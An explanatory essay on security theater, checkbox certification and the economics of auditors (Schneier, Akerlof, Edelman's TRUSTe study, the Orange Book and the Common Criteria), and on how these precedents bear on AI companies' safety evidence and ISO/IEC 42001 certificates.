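# Security theater and checkbox certification as precedents for AI safety

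## Security theater, compliance and what a certificate says

Security theater refers to measures that make people feel more secure while doing little or nothing to make them so. Checkbox compliance, a related habit, means meeting the letter of a security standard at the lowest cost, whatever the effect on security. Both are familiar complaints in information security, where companies have for decades had to convince customers and regulators that their systems are safe, usually with certificates, audit reports and test results. A company's demonstrable security is what it can show outsiders with such evidence, as distinct from its actual security, which is how well its systems withstand the attacks and failures they will meet. Frontier AI companies, which develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, now publish similar evidence about the safety of their models, and information security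 has a long record of how far such evidence should be trusted.

### Feeling and reality

The security technologist Bruce Schneier introduced the term "security theater" in the 2003 book *Beyond Fear*. Barry Popik's *Security Theater*, an entry on the history of the phrase, reproduces the passage in which Schneier wrote that a countermeasure should give people a feeling of security in addition to the reality, but that some "provide the feeling of security instead of the reality". The phrase spread through arguments about the airport checks that the United States brought in after the attacks of 11 September 2001. By 2007 even Kip Hawley, head of the agency that ran those checks, had told *The New York Times* that taking cigarette lighters from passengers was security theater.

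Schneier argues that English uses the word "security" for both a reality and a feeling. *In Praise of Security Theater* (2007) describes the reality as mathematical, based on how probable each risk is and how much a countermeasure reduces it, and the feeling as a psychological reaction to both the risks and the countermeasures. Either can be present without the other, and *The Difference Between Feeling and Reality in Security* (2008) supplies material for most of the four possible combinations. A household with a working burglar alarm is secure and feels secure, while one that bought its alarm from a charlatan feels just as secure but is not. A rabbit that has spotted a fox in its field neither is nor feels secure.

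A new mother in an American maternity ward may fear that someone will abduct her baby, though this is rare. Schneier counted about 233 infant abductions in the United States over 22 years. With some 4 million births a year, that is roughly 1 abduction for every 375,000 births. By comparison, the infant mortality rate was 1 in 145. Hospitals still put radio tags on babies' ankles and alarms on ward doors, and Schneier concluded that the tags were mainly there to calm parents when staff took their babies away for tests.

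Schneier defended the tags on the grounds that when people overestimate a risk, a measure that only reassures them brings their fear closer to the actual risk. Tamper-resistant packaging for medicines did this after the publicised poisonings of the 1980s. A syringe can pierce the seal, but the risk was already minimal, and the packaging helped shoppers see it that way. Schneier even excused the posting of National Guard troops with unloaded guns in airports after September 2001.

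The defence applies only when the risk is low and somebody has measured it. Theater makes people feel safer whatever the risk is, and Schneier added that politicians and corporations usually use it to avoid the work of actually making people safer. CNET's *Bruce Schneier's New View on Security Theater* (2008) praised the definition but objected that Schneier had often treated theater as bad in every case, as though psychology did not matter. Schneier was less forgiving again in *Beyond Security Theater* (2009), which lists the same troops as an example of theater. It argues that such measures use up resources that could go to investigation, intelligence and emergency response, which work but which the public hardly sees. It adds that leaders who want to reassure people should do so directly.

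Schneier argues that people's sense of security differs from their actual security when they cannot notice the difference. To notice it, they need enough good and bad outcomes to compare, and not too much emotion about the subject. People can soon tell from crime rates if a burglar alarm is useless. But if a government installs a national antiterrorism system, and there were no attacks before it and none after, nobody can tell from that whether the system did anything. Buyers of security products face a milder version of the same problem, which affects what sellers find worth offering.

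Schneier's definition of security theater changed slightly. In 2007 he defined it by its purpose, as security designed primarily to make people feel better, and in 2009 by its effect, as security that does nothing to improve their safety. The ankle tags are theater by the first definition but arguably not by the second, since an alarm would still sound if a kidnapper carried a tagged baby through the door. Effect is the better test for certificates because outsiders can seldom find out what a company intended.

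### Theater, weak protection, checkbox compliance and fraud

People who are disappointed in a security measure tend to call it theater, so the word covers several different failings. Schneier's plainest example of actual security theater is the office lobby guard who looks at photo ID. Schneier points out that nobody has explained how confirming that a visitor owns an ID protects the building.

Unlike pure security theater, a coat of epoxy on a circuit gives some protection. FIPS 140 is a US government standard for the tamper-resistance of cryptographic hardware. In the textbook chapter *Assurance and Sustainability*, Ross Anderson (2020) explains that a manufacturer can reach the standard's level 3 by encasing the circuit in epoxy, and that an attacker can break some level 3 devices by scraping the epoxy off with a knife. Level 4 is so much harder that few devices have ever reached it. Epoxy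 does keep out casual probers, but buyers are harmed when they take "level 3" to mean safe from a determined thief.

Checkbox compliance concerns a company's attitude to the standard. Anderson describes how checks that began as ways to find and reduce risk become routine over time, and firms look for the cheapest way to pass them. A photograph in the chapter shows two infusion pumps, which deliver drugs into a patient's vein, with the same model name. A nurse raises the dose by pressing 2 on one pump and 5 on the other. Anderson writes that companies commonly market different devices as one product to keep compliance costs down. This also makes it easier to press the wrong key, the kind of mistake that kills patients. A company can behave like this without lying, and it can even end up safer if the standard is good enough that the cheapest way to pass is to do the protective work.

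Fraud requires a false statement. In January 2021 the defence contractor MORSECORP reported to the Pentagon a score of 104, on a scale from -203 to 110, for its adoption of required security controls. In July 2022 an outside consultant told the company that the true score was -142. The company corrected the entry in June 2023, three months after the government had served it with a subpoena. It admitted these facts in settling allegations that it had made false claims for payment, according to the Department of Justice's *Defense Contractor MORSECORP Inc. Agrees to Pay $4.6 Million* (2025). Leaving the score uncorrected for eleven months after the consultant's warning is harder to excuse than the original self-assessment, which could have been an honest mistake.

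The issuer of a badge can mislead as well. In 2010 the FTC, the US consumer protection agency, charged that ControlScan had given websites security seals after "little or no verification" of their protections. The seals displayed the current date, but ControlScan checked some sites only weekly and never rechecked others after first approving them. The company settled without admitting a violation.

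Prosecutors and regulators can act on a false score or a false date, but they have much weaker grounds to act when a company truthfully reports that it passed an easy test.

### How a certificate comes about

Anderson distinguishes assurance, which is about whether a system will work and how its builders can be sure, from compliance, which is about satisfying other people that it will. Assurance here means justified confidence that a system will not fail in a particular way. Certificates are meant to pass that confidence from people who have examined a system to people who have not, and different schemes do this in much the same steps.

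One example is SOC 2, a report by US accountants on a company's security controls, the procedures and technical safeguards that protect its systems and data. Pierce (2026), a practising auditor, writes in *What Is SOC 2 Compliance?* that customers ask most online software companies, data centres and managed service providers for a SOC 2 report during the sales process. Companies advertise the report as a certificate, although it is technically an accountant's opinion.

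The process starts with a standard. For SOC 2, this is the *2017 Trust Services Criteria for Security, Availability, Processing Integrity, Confidentiality, and Privacy* (2020), written by the AICPA, the professional body of American accountants. Only security is normally compulsory among the five subjects in the title. Cloud companies most often add availability and confidentiality, according to *Key Elements of a SOC 2 Report*, by the accounting firm Sensiba. *SOC Reporting Services*, by another accounting firm, GBQ, explains that the criteria are high-level objectives and that each company designs its own controls to meet them. Two companies with clean reports may therefore protect themselves in quite different ways.

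Next, the sponsor, the company that wants the report, decides which systems, risks and period are in scope. The AICPA allows its criteria to be applied to a whole company, a division, a single function or one type of information. In practice, a SOC 2 examination generally covers the system behind a particular service. *Comparison of SOC 1, SOC 2, and SOC for Cybersecurity Examinations* (2022) notes that when that system depends on a supplier, management can exclude the supplier's services from the scope.

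The sponsor then writes a description of its system and a formal assertion that the controls were suitable and, if the report covers a period of time, that they worked. It gathers evidence to support these, such as policies, screenshots of settings, training records and background check results, often using specialised software.

An examiner, here an independent accounting firm that the sponsor usually selects and pays, tests the evidence. For a Type I report, it examines the design of the controls at a single point in time. For a Type II report, it also tests whether they operated over a period, which the audit firm KirkpatrickPrice puts at six months or more and the website SOC2Auditors at three to twelve months. Suppose a company's rule is to close the accounts of departing staff within a day. For a Type I report, the auditor reads the rule and confirms that a process exists to carry it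 out. For a Type II report, the auditor also compares departure dates with account closure dates for a sample of the people who left during the period, but does not check the rest.

The Type II report contains the system description, management's assertion, the auditor's opinion, and a list of the tests with their results. The opinion concerns whether the controls gave "reasonable assurance" that the company met its own service commitments and system requirements, judged by the AICPA's criteria. It does not require that a skilled attacker tried to break in and failed.

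The last role is that of the relying party, who trusts the result and suffers if it is wrong. The *Comparison of SOC 1, SOC 2, and SOC for Cybersecurity Examinations* describes a SOC 2 report as restricted to readers who understand the system, its risks and how the controls address them. A business customer can usually obtain the report and read about its scope and any failed tests, but a member of the public sees a badge on a web page that includes none of this information.

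The arrangement depends on these parties being separate. In March 2026 an anonymous client of Delve, a start-up that sells compliance software, alleged that they were not. The client, writing as deepdelver (2026) in *Delve*, claimed that the company gave customers ready-made minutes of board meetings that never took place, drafted the auditors' conclusions, and published a page describing a customer's excellent security before the customer had done any work. Delve disputes the allegations and, according to Inc., attributes the similarity of its clients' reports to standard industry templates. If the account is accurate, one company was producing both the evidence and the verdict on it, and a customer's own customers could not have known this from the badge.

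Four other schemes come up repeatedly in the security record:

- ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing information security, against which companies obtain certificates; arc42's *SOC 2* describes it as the preferred choice in international markets, with SOC 2 favoured by American business buyers.
- PCI DSS is the payment card industry's standard for companies that handle card data.
- FedRAMP is the programme through which the US government authorises cloud services for federal use.
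- The Common Criteria are an international scheme for evaluating products such as smartcards and firewalls, at levels of rigour that run from EAL1, which functional testing is enough to reach, to EAL7, which demands a formally verified design.

### What AI companies show

Frontier AI companies offer customers, regulators and the public six main kinds of safety evidence:

- A safety framework is a published policy on which risks the company tests for and what it does when it finds them. It is meant to show that the company settled its limits before it had a finished model to sell.
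- A system card is the report on testing and safeguards that accompanies a model, and it is meant to show what the company found in that model and what it did in response.
- Red teaming, in which testers try to draw harmful behaviour out of a model, is meant to show how the safeguards stand up to someone who wants to defeat them.
- Benchmark scores, which come from fixed sets of questions or tasks, are meant to show how a model compares with others on a particular trait, such as how often it refuses dangerous requests.
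- Outside evaluations, by government institutes or independent research groups, are meant to show that the findings do not rest on the company's word alone.
- Management certificates, such as those for ISO/IEC 42001, an AI counterpart of ISO 27001, are meant to show that the company has orderly procedures for handling AI risks.

The two fields have also begun to share institutions. Bramwell (2026), in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*, reported in October that the AICPA had joined the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company in offering a certification for AI systems and agents. The partners describe it as the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risk these systems pose. A review of business risk need not cover harm to people who never signed a contract.

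Much of the other evidence about AI safety involves fewer separate parties than a SOC 2 report does. A company that publishes a safety framework writes its own standard, decides the scope of the tests, runs many of them itself and writes the system card. The evidence can still be accurate, and a developer may well know more about its model than any outsider. But Schneier argued that people can notice a difference between feeling secure and being secure only if they have enough good and bad outcomes to compare, and for the gravest harms that safety frameworks address, there are few such outcomes or none. People who rely on the evidence therefore have little else to go on. The security record can help show when such evidence reflects actual safety and when it mainly reflects a company's ability to produce evidence.

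## Why buyers reward the security they can see

Software sellers usually know more than their customers about how secure their products are. Customers therefore pay for evidence of security they can see, which gives sellers a reason to spend money on that evidence even when the same money would buy more protection elsewhere. In economics, the market for lemons model shows how good products can disappear when buyers cannot judge quality, and signalling theory shows when a certificate can bring them back.

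### The market for lemons

The economist George Akerlof developed the first idea with used cars. Ross Anderson and the computer scientist Tyler Moore retell his example in a passage reproduced in TaoSecurity's *Excerpts from Ross Anderson / Tyler Moore Paper* (2007). A town has 100 used cars for sale. Fifty are well maintained and worth $2,000 each, and 50 are "lemons" worth $1,000. The sellers know which is which, but the buyers don't. Buyers might offer the average of $1,500, but nobody with a good car will sell at that price, so only the lemons are left and the market price falls to about $1,000. Anderson and Moore apply this to antivirus software, where users who can't tell good products from bad might as well buy a $10 product instead of a better one for $20.

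Adding production costs shows what the market loses. Suppose that half the products of some kind are secure and half are not. Buyers who could tell them apart would pay 100 for a secure product, which costs 80 to make, and 40 for an insecure one, which costs 20. Buyers who cannot tell them apart offer the average value:

0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 40 = 70

Secure sellers would lose 10 on every sale at that price, so they leave. Buyers eventually notice that only insecure products remain, and the price falls to 40. Some buyers would still pay more than 80 for a secure product, but they have no way to find one.

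The outcome depends on how common insecure products are. If a share *q* of products is secure, buyers offer 40 + 60*q*. Secure sellers stay only if that offer is at least 80, which requires *q* to be at least two-thirds. Up to a third of products can therefore be insecure, but if the share is any higher, all the secure sellers leave at once.

In *Assurance and Sustainability*, Anderson writes that security has been a lemons market "for generations". An 1853 book on locksmithing defended publishing the trade's secrets because burglars already knew them and only the locksmiths' customers did not. Large technology companies may now employ enough experts to assess a professional security product, but Anderson says even the biggest banks do not. Anderson once sat on an interbank security standards committee where only about four people understood the subject. When customers rely on a brand name,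 Anderson adds, the vendor may as well buy advertisements as hire security engineers.

Financial Cryptography's *Ruminations on the State of the Security Nation* (2010) objects that the model requires well-informed sellers, whereas sellers of security know as little as buyers. *The Market for Silver Bullets* compares security with several kinds of market in which information is poor, including Akerlof's. In a survey commissioned by Microsoft and the security company RSA, nearly all companies rated their own security controls as equally effective, although the number and cost of their incidents varied widely. The respondents were buyers and users of security products, so the survey is weak evidence of what vendors know, and Financial Cryptography concedes that it does not settle the dispute. But it suggests that a company seeking a certificate may not know how secure it is. If so, an examiner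 would have to discover the facts, because the company would have no private knowledge to pass on.

A message quoted by Leichter (2007), in *interesting paper on the economics of security*, raises another objection, that security products differ from used cars. Each used car is unique, and nobody can know in advance how well it will run. Copies of a program are alike, so one competent test could inform every buyer. This weakens the case for expecting a lemons market wherever such tests exist. It also explains the appeal of certificates, which let thousands of customers share the cost of one examination.

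### When a certificate separates good sellers from bad

The economist Michael Spence studied signals, which Financial Cryptography (2006) describes as proxies for the information people are looking for. In his example, employers cannot see how able an applicant is, but a university degree is evidence of ability if able people find it easier to earn. Similarly, a certificate separates secure firms from insecure ones only if getting it is worth the expense for secure firms but not for insecure ones.

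In the example above, suppose buyers trust a certificate and pay 100 for certified products and 40 for the rest. A secure seller gains at most 20 from being certified, because its product costs 80 to make and it would otherwise leave the market. An insecure seller gains 60, the difference in price. The certificate therefore works if it costs secure sellers less than 20 and insecure sellers more than 60. A demanding examination might cost a well-run company 10, because its systems are already in order. It might cost a careless company 70, because that company would have to repair or hide many problems first, so only the well-run company would apply.

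Suppose the certificate is a questionnaire that anybody can complete for 5. Both kinds of seller get it, so half the certified products are insecure. Once buyers realise this, they offer 70 again, and the secure sellers leave as before. The insecure sellers will keep paying for the certificate as long as enough buyers still believe in it.

A higher fee doesn't solve the problem. If the certificate costs every seller 30, secure sellers can't afford it, but insecure sellers make 50 on each sale to a buyer who trusts it, compared with 20 without it. Buyers who look for the certificate would then find only insecure products. The certificate needs to cost more for companies with worse security.

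### The TRUSTe study

In the early 2000s, many websites displayed seals from TRUSTe, the best-known of the organisations that certified sites' privacy practices. *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) tested whether these seals helped users find trustworthy sites. A seal should raise a rational user's trust only if trustworthy sites are more likely to hold it than untrustworthy ones. Testing this requires a measure of trustworthiness independent of the certifier.

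Edelman took the measure from SiteAdvisor, a company whose software visited and tested websites. The software entered a different email address into each form it found and counted the messages each address received. It also downloaded the programs that sites offered, installed them on separate virtual computers and scanned for spyware. Other tests looked for scams, excessive pop-ups and links to bad sites. Edelman, who disclosed a seat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, combined these ratings with the certifiers' membership lists and an American internet provider's list of the most visited sites.

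The sample contained about 529,000 sites, 924 of which had TRUSTe's seal. SiteAdvisor rated 50 of those 924 sites (5.4%) untrustworthy, compared with 13,148 of the 528,457 others (2.5%). A user who knew nothing else about a site should therefore have trusted it slightly less on seeing the seal.

The seal still had a statistically significant negative association with trustworthiness when Edelman controlled for traffic and for whether a site's address ended in .com, .org or something else. Complex sites might also fail automated tests more often because they give the software more to test, so Edelman compared only sites with downloads or email forms. The association was weaker among these sites but still significant.

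BBBOnline, a rival seal linked to the Better Business Bureau, did better, with only 3 of its 287 certified sites in the sample (about 1%) untrustworthy. Its top annual fee was $7,000, close to TRUSTe's $7,999, so price does not explain the difference. BBBOnline required applicants to belong to a local Better Business Bureau with a satisfactory record of handling complaints, and it evaluated them in detail. TRUSTe relied mainly on what applicants said about themselves. A bad company can pay a fee as easily as a good one, but it will find a clean complaints record harder to produce. Edelman concluded that BBBOnline's seal had positive but limited value. That is a little generous, because the positive association falls just short of statistical significance, and with only three untrustworthy sites, a few more would have changed the result.

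The stricter process was also slow. BBBOnline had issued only 631 privacy seals and had a backlog of applicants, and it later closed the programme to new applicants. The Better Business Bureau's other seal, for reliability, had some 50,000 members and involved less scrutiny of each. Edelman found those members somewhat less trustworthy than the holders of the privacy seal.

Edelman suggests that some users are slow to learn that TRUSTe's seal is a poor guide, so the good reputation of the first members helps to sell the seal to later, less trustworthy ones. The membership lists fit this account. None of the 28 members in January 1998 was untrustworthy by SiteAdvisor's later ratings, compared with 1.8% of members in January 2000 and 3.4% in January 2006. These figures are weaker evidence than the main comparison because they depend on sites not having changed their behaviour over the years.

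### TRUSTe's reply

Edelman first posted the study in September 2006, and TRUSTe (2006) responded the same month. TRUSTe said that 12% of applicants failed to earn certification and that all the others had to change their policies, practices or websites first. It also objected to the use of SiteAdvisor as the standard, saying that SiteAdvisor was not an authority on privacy and sometimes erred towards calling sites untrustworthy, whereas TRUSTe would err towards calling them trustworthy.

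The objection about privacy has some merit. TRUSTe's rules for websites did not restrict the software a site offered or the amount of email it sent. A site could fill its users' inboxes and still comply, as long as it disclosed what it did with their addresses. The study therefore shows that the rules left out much of what users care about, not that TRUSTe misapplied them. A user who sees a seal with the word "trust" in it is unlikely to know about these omissions.

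The 12% refusal rate is less persuasive. TRUSTe turned some applicants away, but the certified group was still worse than the uncertified one. TRUSTe also did not say whether the required changes were substantial or just edits to a privacy policy.

TRUSTe also responded about four certified sites that Edelman had singled out. It said that two of them, Direct Revenue and Maxmoolah, had left the programme, that a third, FunWebProducts, had been listed because of a database error, and that the fourth, Webhancer, would have to submit its software to a new certification scheme. Edelman replied in *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness* that Direct Revenue, whose advertising software was known to install itself without consent, had held the seal for at least eight months, and Maxmoolah for more than 13. In a test, an email address given to Maxmoolah received 485 messages a week. Removing a site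 after a critic names it is better than keeping it, but it does not help people who had already relied on the seal.

Edelman and TRUSTe disagreed partly about what a seal is for. In a comment under TRUSTe's reply, Carolyn Hodge wrote that Edelman's job was to weed out bad companies and that TRUSTe's was to make companies change. A programme that admits poor performers to improve them may do some good, but users then cannot rely on its seal to identify companies that are already safe. TRUSTe also earned fees from the sites it approved, so, like most examiners, it had a financial incentive to approve them.

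The study shows that worse sites were more likely to hold the seal, but it doesn't show that the seal made them worse. It also covers only one market, about twenty years ago, and other studies have found that certification can reduce harm. Still, the study is strong evidence that a well-known certificate can mislead buyers for years and stay on the market.

### ISO/IEC 42001

The closest equivalent for AI companies is certification to ISO/IEC 42001, which came out in December 2023. Anda Bologa of CEPA, a policy institute, calls it AI's first "global trust mark". Private certification bodies carry out the audits. Certificates typically last three years, with annual surveillance audits, according to *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026).

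The standard covers a company's AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and procedures it uses to handle AI risks. The company must assign responsibility, assess risks, document its decisions, monitor performance and respond to problems. An auditor checks whether it does these things, which is different from evaluating the AI itself. *CEDAR-42001* (2026) makes this distinction for AI that controls physical machines, noting that the certificate does not establish that a deployed system is safe or secure.

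Companies also have a lot of freedom in how they meet the standard. Google Cloud's *ISO/IEC 42001* notes that the standard "does not mandate specific AI controls", and *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* explains that it leaves the definition of unacceptable risk to context, contracts or the law. Suppose one developer refuses to release a model that gives useful help with making a biological weapon, while another accepts a small amount of such help. Both could pass if they record their reasoning, assign someone to the risk and monitor it as planned.

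Several frontier AI companies hold the certificate:

- Anthropic announced its certificate in January 2025. It covers the Claude models, their deployment and the research and development that supports them.
- OpenAI's certificate covers the development and deployment of its models and products.
- Google's covers Google Cloud Platform, Google Workspace and the Gemini app.
- Microsoft has certificates for products that include Microsoft 365 Copilot and the models it hosts on Azure, some of which are OpenAI's.

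Amazon's cloud division and IBM are also on CEPA's list of large holders. Meta and xAI are not, though the list may be incomplete. The details about Anthropic and OpenAI come from *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026), which checked both certificates in a public register. The same firm, Schellman, issued both. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has published its statement of applicability, which lists the standard's controls that the company applies.

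Companies sometimes describe the certificate in broader terms than the audit supports. Anthropic (2025) fairly described it as independent validation of the company's framework for managing risk, but also hoped it would assure the public of Anthropic's "strong commitment to AI safety". Microsoft wrote that its hosted models "are validated by an independent third party", although the auditor had examined the system for managing them. EY CertifyPoint was more careful in a similar certificate for Google's quality management system, which disclaims "any form of assurance on the performance of the organization".

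### Could a careless company get one?

A disorganised company would probably struggle to get an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, because it would have to find out what AI it uses, put people in charge of the risks and keep records for the auditor. CEPA warns that small vendors may struggle to afford consultants and auditors.

A company that is well organised but careless about its models would have a much easier time getting certified. *Interplay of ISMS and AIMS in context of the EU AI Act* (2024) argues that a company can build an AI management system "with minimal effort" on top of one for information security, which most large technology companies already have. BCG, a consulting firm, holds the same certificate as the frontier developers and was among the first 100 organisations to get it (BCG, 2026). A 2026 audit of Microsoft 365 Copilot found no failures to meet the standard and suggested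 no improvements, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft’s Copilot trust test*. The result alone cannot show whether Microsoft manages Copilot very well or the standard is easy for a large company to meet.

The cost of the certificate therefore seems to depend mostly on a company's size and existing paperwork, and only weakly on how safe its models are. If so, the certificate fails Spence's condition as a signal of model safety, though it may still separate companies with orderly procedures from those without. This is an inference from the standard's design. Nobody has studied ISO/IEC 42001 the way Edelman studied TRUSTe, and *LAAF* (2026) notes that evidence on its adoption "remains thin" because accredited certification began only in 2024–2025.

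Audits can be designed to demand more effort from careless companies than from careful ones. Bodkin and colleagues propose that independent auditors choose a piece of a laboratory's research and ask the people responsible to explain it at short notice, without help from AI. A team that understands its work would spend about ninety minutes per person, while a team that had approved AI-written code without reading it would have a great deal to learn first. No frontier company has tried this yet. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) calls for outside auditors to verify developers' safety claims using deep access to non-public information. It notes that most outside assessments today rely on public information and publicly available products. A company would find it harder to stage a good impression for an auditor who can inspect the systems its documents describe.

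### What business customers ask for

A stronger certificate would change companies' behaviour only if customers rewarded it, and little public evidence shows what business customers ask AI vendors about safety. Bright Defense's *ISO 42001 Drives Shift to Formal AI Governance* (2026) claims that business customers increasingly want proof that a vendor can govern its AI, and that vendors without such proof may face longer questionnaires and slower sales. Bright Defense sells compliance services, so it benefits if readers believe this. It admits that it found no official count of certificates and that nobody knows how soon buyers will require one by default.

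What vendors choose to show is indirect evidence of what buyers want. OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026) lists which audits cover each of its eight enterprise products. It has columns for SOC 2, ISO 27001 and the privacy standard ISO 27701, with FedRAMP and a similar Texas programme for the two government products, but none for how the models behave. OpenAI's *Trust Portal*, where customers begin their security reviews, is also mostly about data security and privacy. OpenAI's *Security & privacy* does include ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for AI management, among its accreditations. Customers may ask about model safety in private, and OpenAI publishes system cards elsewhere, but these pages suggest that business buyers mainly want to know what will happen to their data.

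It would be sensible for buyers to put their own security first. A bank will suffer if its chatbot leaks customer records, but it loses little if a stranger uses the same model to plan an attack on somebody else. The lemons model assumes that buyers would pay for hidden quality if they could see it, but they might not pay for safety that protects other people, even if they could see it.

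## Who chooses and pays the examiner

In most certification schemes, the sponsor chooses and pays the examiner, which gives examiners a reason to be lenient. How lenient they can be depends on what buyers will accept. Governments have also tried doing the examinations themselves, which caused different problems.

### The forum shopping model

Forum shopping originally meant a litigant's search for a friendly court. Lerner and Tirole (2006), in *A Model of Forum Shopping, with Special Reference to Standard Setting Organizations*, apply the idea to anyone who needs a more or less independent certifier to vouch for a product. Their model has three stages:

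1. The sponsor chooses a certifier. Some certifiers sympathise more with sponsors, and others care more about users.
2. The certifier studies the product and decides whether to endorse it. It may first demand changes to the price or the design.
3. Users decide whether to adopt the product.

The sponsor faces a trade-off. A tougher certifier is less likely to approve the product, but its approval makes users more willing to buy.

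Chiao, Lerner and Tirole (2006), in *The Rules of Standard Setting Organizations*, give a compact version of the mathematics. A user who adopts the product gets a benefit of

U = *a* + *b* + *c*

where *a* is the product's known appeal, *b* is its hidden quality and *c* is the value of any concessions the sponsor makes to users. Users adopt the product if they expect U to be at least zero. Concessions cost the sponsor money, so its profit, π(*c*), falls as *c* rises.

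The certifier finds out *b*. It cares about the users' benefit plus α times the sponsor's profit, where α measures how friendly the certifier is to sponsors. It therefore endorses the product if

*a* + *b* + *c* + απ(*c*) ≥ 0

A certifier with an α of zero endorses only products that leave users no worse off. One with a higher α also endorses some products that harm users, if the sponsor profits enough. Users know this, so they take an endorsement to mean only that *b* is above the certifier's minimum, and they adopt the product if the average quality above that minimum is good enough. The sponsor picks the α and *c* that maximize its expected profit while keeping users willing to adopt.

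In this version of the model, the sponsor doesn't know *b* either. The model is therefore not open to Financial Cryptography's objection to the market for lemons, that sellers of security know as little about its quality as buyers do.

The main result is that sponsors of attractive products choose friendlier examiners and make fewer concessions, because a weak endorsement is enough to persuade users who already want the product. A sponsor with a less appealing product has to accept a tougher examiner and make more concessions. The companies whose products customers want most are therefore under the least pressure to find a strict examiner.

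### A strict laboratory and a lenient one

Suppose 40 of every 100 products are secure, and neither sellers nor buyers know which. Two laboratories offer certificates at the same price. Both approve all 40 secure products, but the strict laboratory also approves 6 of the 60 insecure ones, while the lenient laboratory approves 30.

| | Strict laboratory | Lenient laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Products approved, out of 100 | 46 | 70 |
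| Share of approved products that are secure | 87% | 57% |
| Seller's chance of a sale if buyers need 50% confidence | 46% | 70% |
| Seller's chance of a sale if buyers need 80% confidence | 46% | 0% |

Without a certificate, buyers are 40% confident that a product is secure, and the seller can have it certified by either a lenient or a strict laboratory. If buyers need to be 50% confident before they buy, either certificate will persuade them, so the seller goes to the lenient laboratory. If they need to be 80% confident, the lenient laboratory's certificate won't persuade them, so the seller goes to the strict one.

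Sellers could choose a laboratory of any strictness, so they would pick one whose approvals only just satisfied buyers. If buyers required at least 50% of certified products to be secure, that laboratory would approve 40 insecure products along with the 40 secure ones. If they required 80%, it would approve only 10 insecure products. The insecure share of certified products would therefore fall from a half to a fifth solely because buyers demanded more.

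The lenient laboratory could also win back the demanding buyers by requiring repairs. Suppose every seller it approves must make a repair, and this fixes 20 of the 30 insecure products. Then 60 of its 70 approved products are secure, or 86%, which is above the 80% these buyers need. The seller's chance of a sale is again 70%, compared with 46% at the strict laboratory. The repair is worth making if it costs less than about a third of the profit on a sale.

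All this assumes that buyers know which laboratory issued a certificate and how strict that laboratory is. If every certificate looks the same, a seller that moves from the strict laboratory to the lenient one raises its chance of approval from 46% to 70%, and buyers cannot penalise it. Other sellers have the same reason to move. Once they all move, buyers who wanted 80% confidence get 57%. If buyers find out, they will stop trusting the strict laboratory's certificates too.

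### When competition makes examiners stricter

In *Assurance and Sustainability*, Anderson calls the usual outcome of such choices "the principle of maximum complacency". Owners seek a single certifier's endorsement and resist pressure to improve the product.

Anderson describes some exceptions. Campaign groups compete to certify products as sustainable, but they care more about the result for users than the sponsors do, and no single sponsor controls the quality they are certifying. Elite universities also compete without making their degrees easy, because students have no market power and enough employers pay extra for their graduates. The company Bitsight rates firms' security by scanning the internet for unpatched servers and other signs of weakness, which it can do without the firms' cooperation. Insurers rely heavily on its scores, so it has to stay more accurate than rival raters.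 Anderson thinks its ratings have brought more honesty than most schemes run by governments and audit firms.

Competition among examiners improves quality when they compete for the trust of those who rely on their findings, but lowers it when they compete for business from sponsors who only need a pass.

Chiao and colleagues tested parts of the model on nearly 60 organisations that set technical standards, mostly in computing, electronics and telecommunications. As the model predicts, organisations that favoured sponsors demanded fewer concessions from them, and the pattern was clearer where an organisation had many rivals. The pattern may not hold when there are only a few certifiers, because a certifier that favours sponsors may need to demand large concessions before anyone will believe its endorsement. The study supports the general logic of forum shopping, but it measured concessions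 on patent licences, and its sample included no security laboratories.

### From the Orange Book to the Common Criteria

Computer security offers a rough test of the model because governments first examined products themselves and later let vendors choose the examiner. The US Department of Defense's 1983 *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria*, known as the Orange Book, sorted systems into classes from D (minimal protection) to A1 (formally verified design). The National Security Agency (NSA) examined products that government users wanted to buy, and taxpayers paid, so the government both did the examining and relied on the results.

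These examiners had little reason to please vendors. Lipner's *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* says that a draft of the criteria had named IBM's RACF security software as a candidate for class C2. In 1984 the evaluators put it in the lower class C1. Discussion at the time centred on its failure to ensure that new files contained no data left over from deleted ones. A competing product that did prevent this received a C2 rating.

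But Anderson says that an evaluation could take two or three years, by which time the product was obsolete. The market for evaluated products therefore stayed small, and prices stayed high. Lipner lists 76 evaluations completed between 1984 and 1998, including repeat evaluations of the same products, with only two in some years.

Paying the examiner from public funds evidently does not prevent checkbox compliance. The NSA's evaluators demanded extensive design documents even for the lower security classes, where the Orange Book required little. Vendors hired people to write documents that satisfied the evaluators but did not guide the developers.

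The NSA expected customers to want the higher classes, but most did not. By 1990 only two general-purpose operating systems had reached class B2 or above, and Digital Equipment cancelled its high-security evaluation that year for lack of a market. The government had already begun promoting the lower class, C2, in the late 1980s with the slogan "C2 by '92". In the model's terms, buyers had a low threshold. However, the higher classes also required strict controls on the flow of classified information, which commercial customers did not need, so their reluctance does not prove they were indifferent to security.

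Lipner, who reviewed the Orange Book before publication and later ran a security programme at Microsoft, concludes that the book's negatives appear to outweigh its positives. This is partly a vendor's view, but the small number of high-security products supports it.

European governments developed a shared scheme called ITSEC to help their defence contractors compete with American ones. Under ITSEC the vendor, rather than the government, arranged the evaluation, which Anderson calls "a pernicious innovation". Vendors began to look for the laboratory that would ask the fewest questions, charge the least or finish soonest. A laboratory could in theory lose its licence for cutting corners, but Anderson says none ever did.

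The Common Criteria replaced both schemes at the end of the 1990s and kept the European arrangement. Vendors pay licensed laboratories for all but the highest levels of evaluation, and every participating country is supposed to recognise the results. The scheme handles many more products than the Orange Book did, with 1,472 on its certified list in 2020.

Mutual recognition also makes strict and lenient laboratories hard to tell apart. Anderson reports that evaluations in Germany are almost impossibly difficult, that the Netherlands is in the middle, and that laboratories in Spain and Hungary are allowed to be lenient with sponsors. An evaluation in Germany may cost three times as much as one in Hungary. Officials cannot say this publicly without causing a diplomatic incident, so most buyers never hear it. For a time, a committee of European intelligence agencies kept laboratories honest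 when they evaluated smartcards and similar devices, which suggests that a well-informed party that relies on the certificates can restrain the laboratories vendors hire. Britain left the scheme in 2019.

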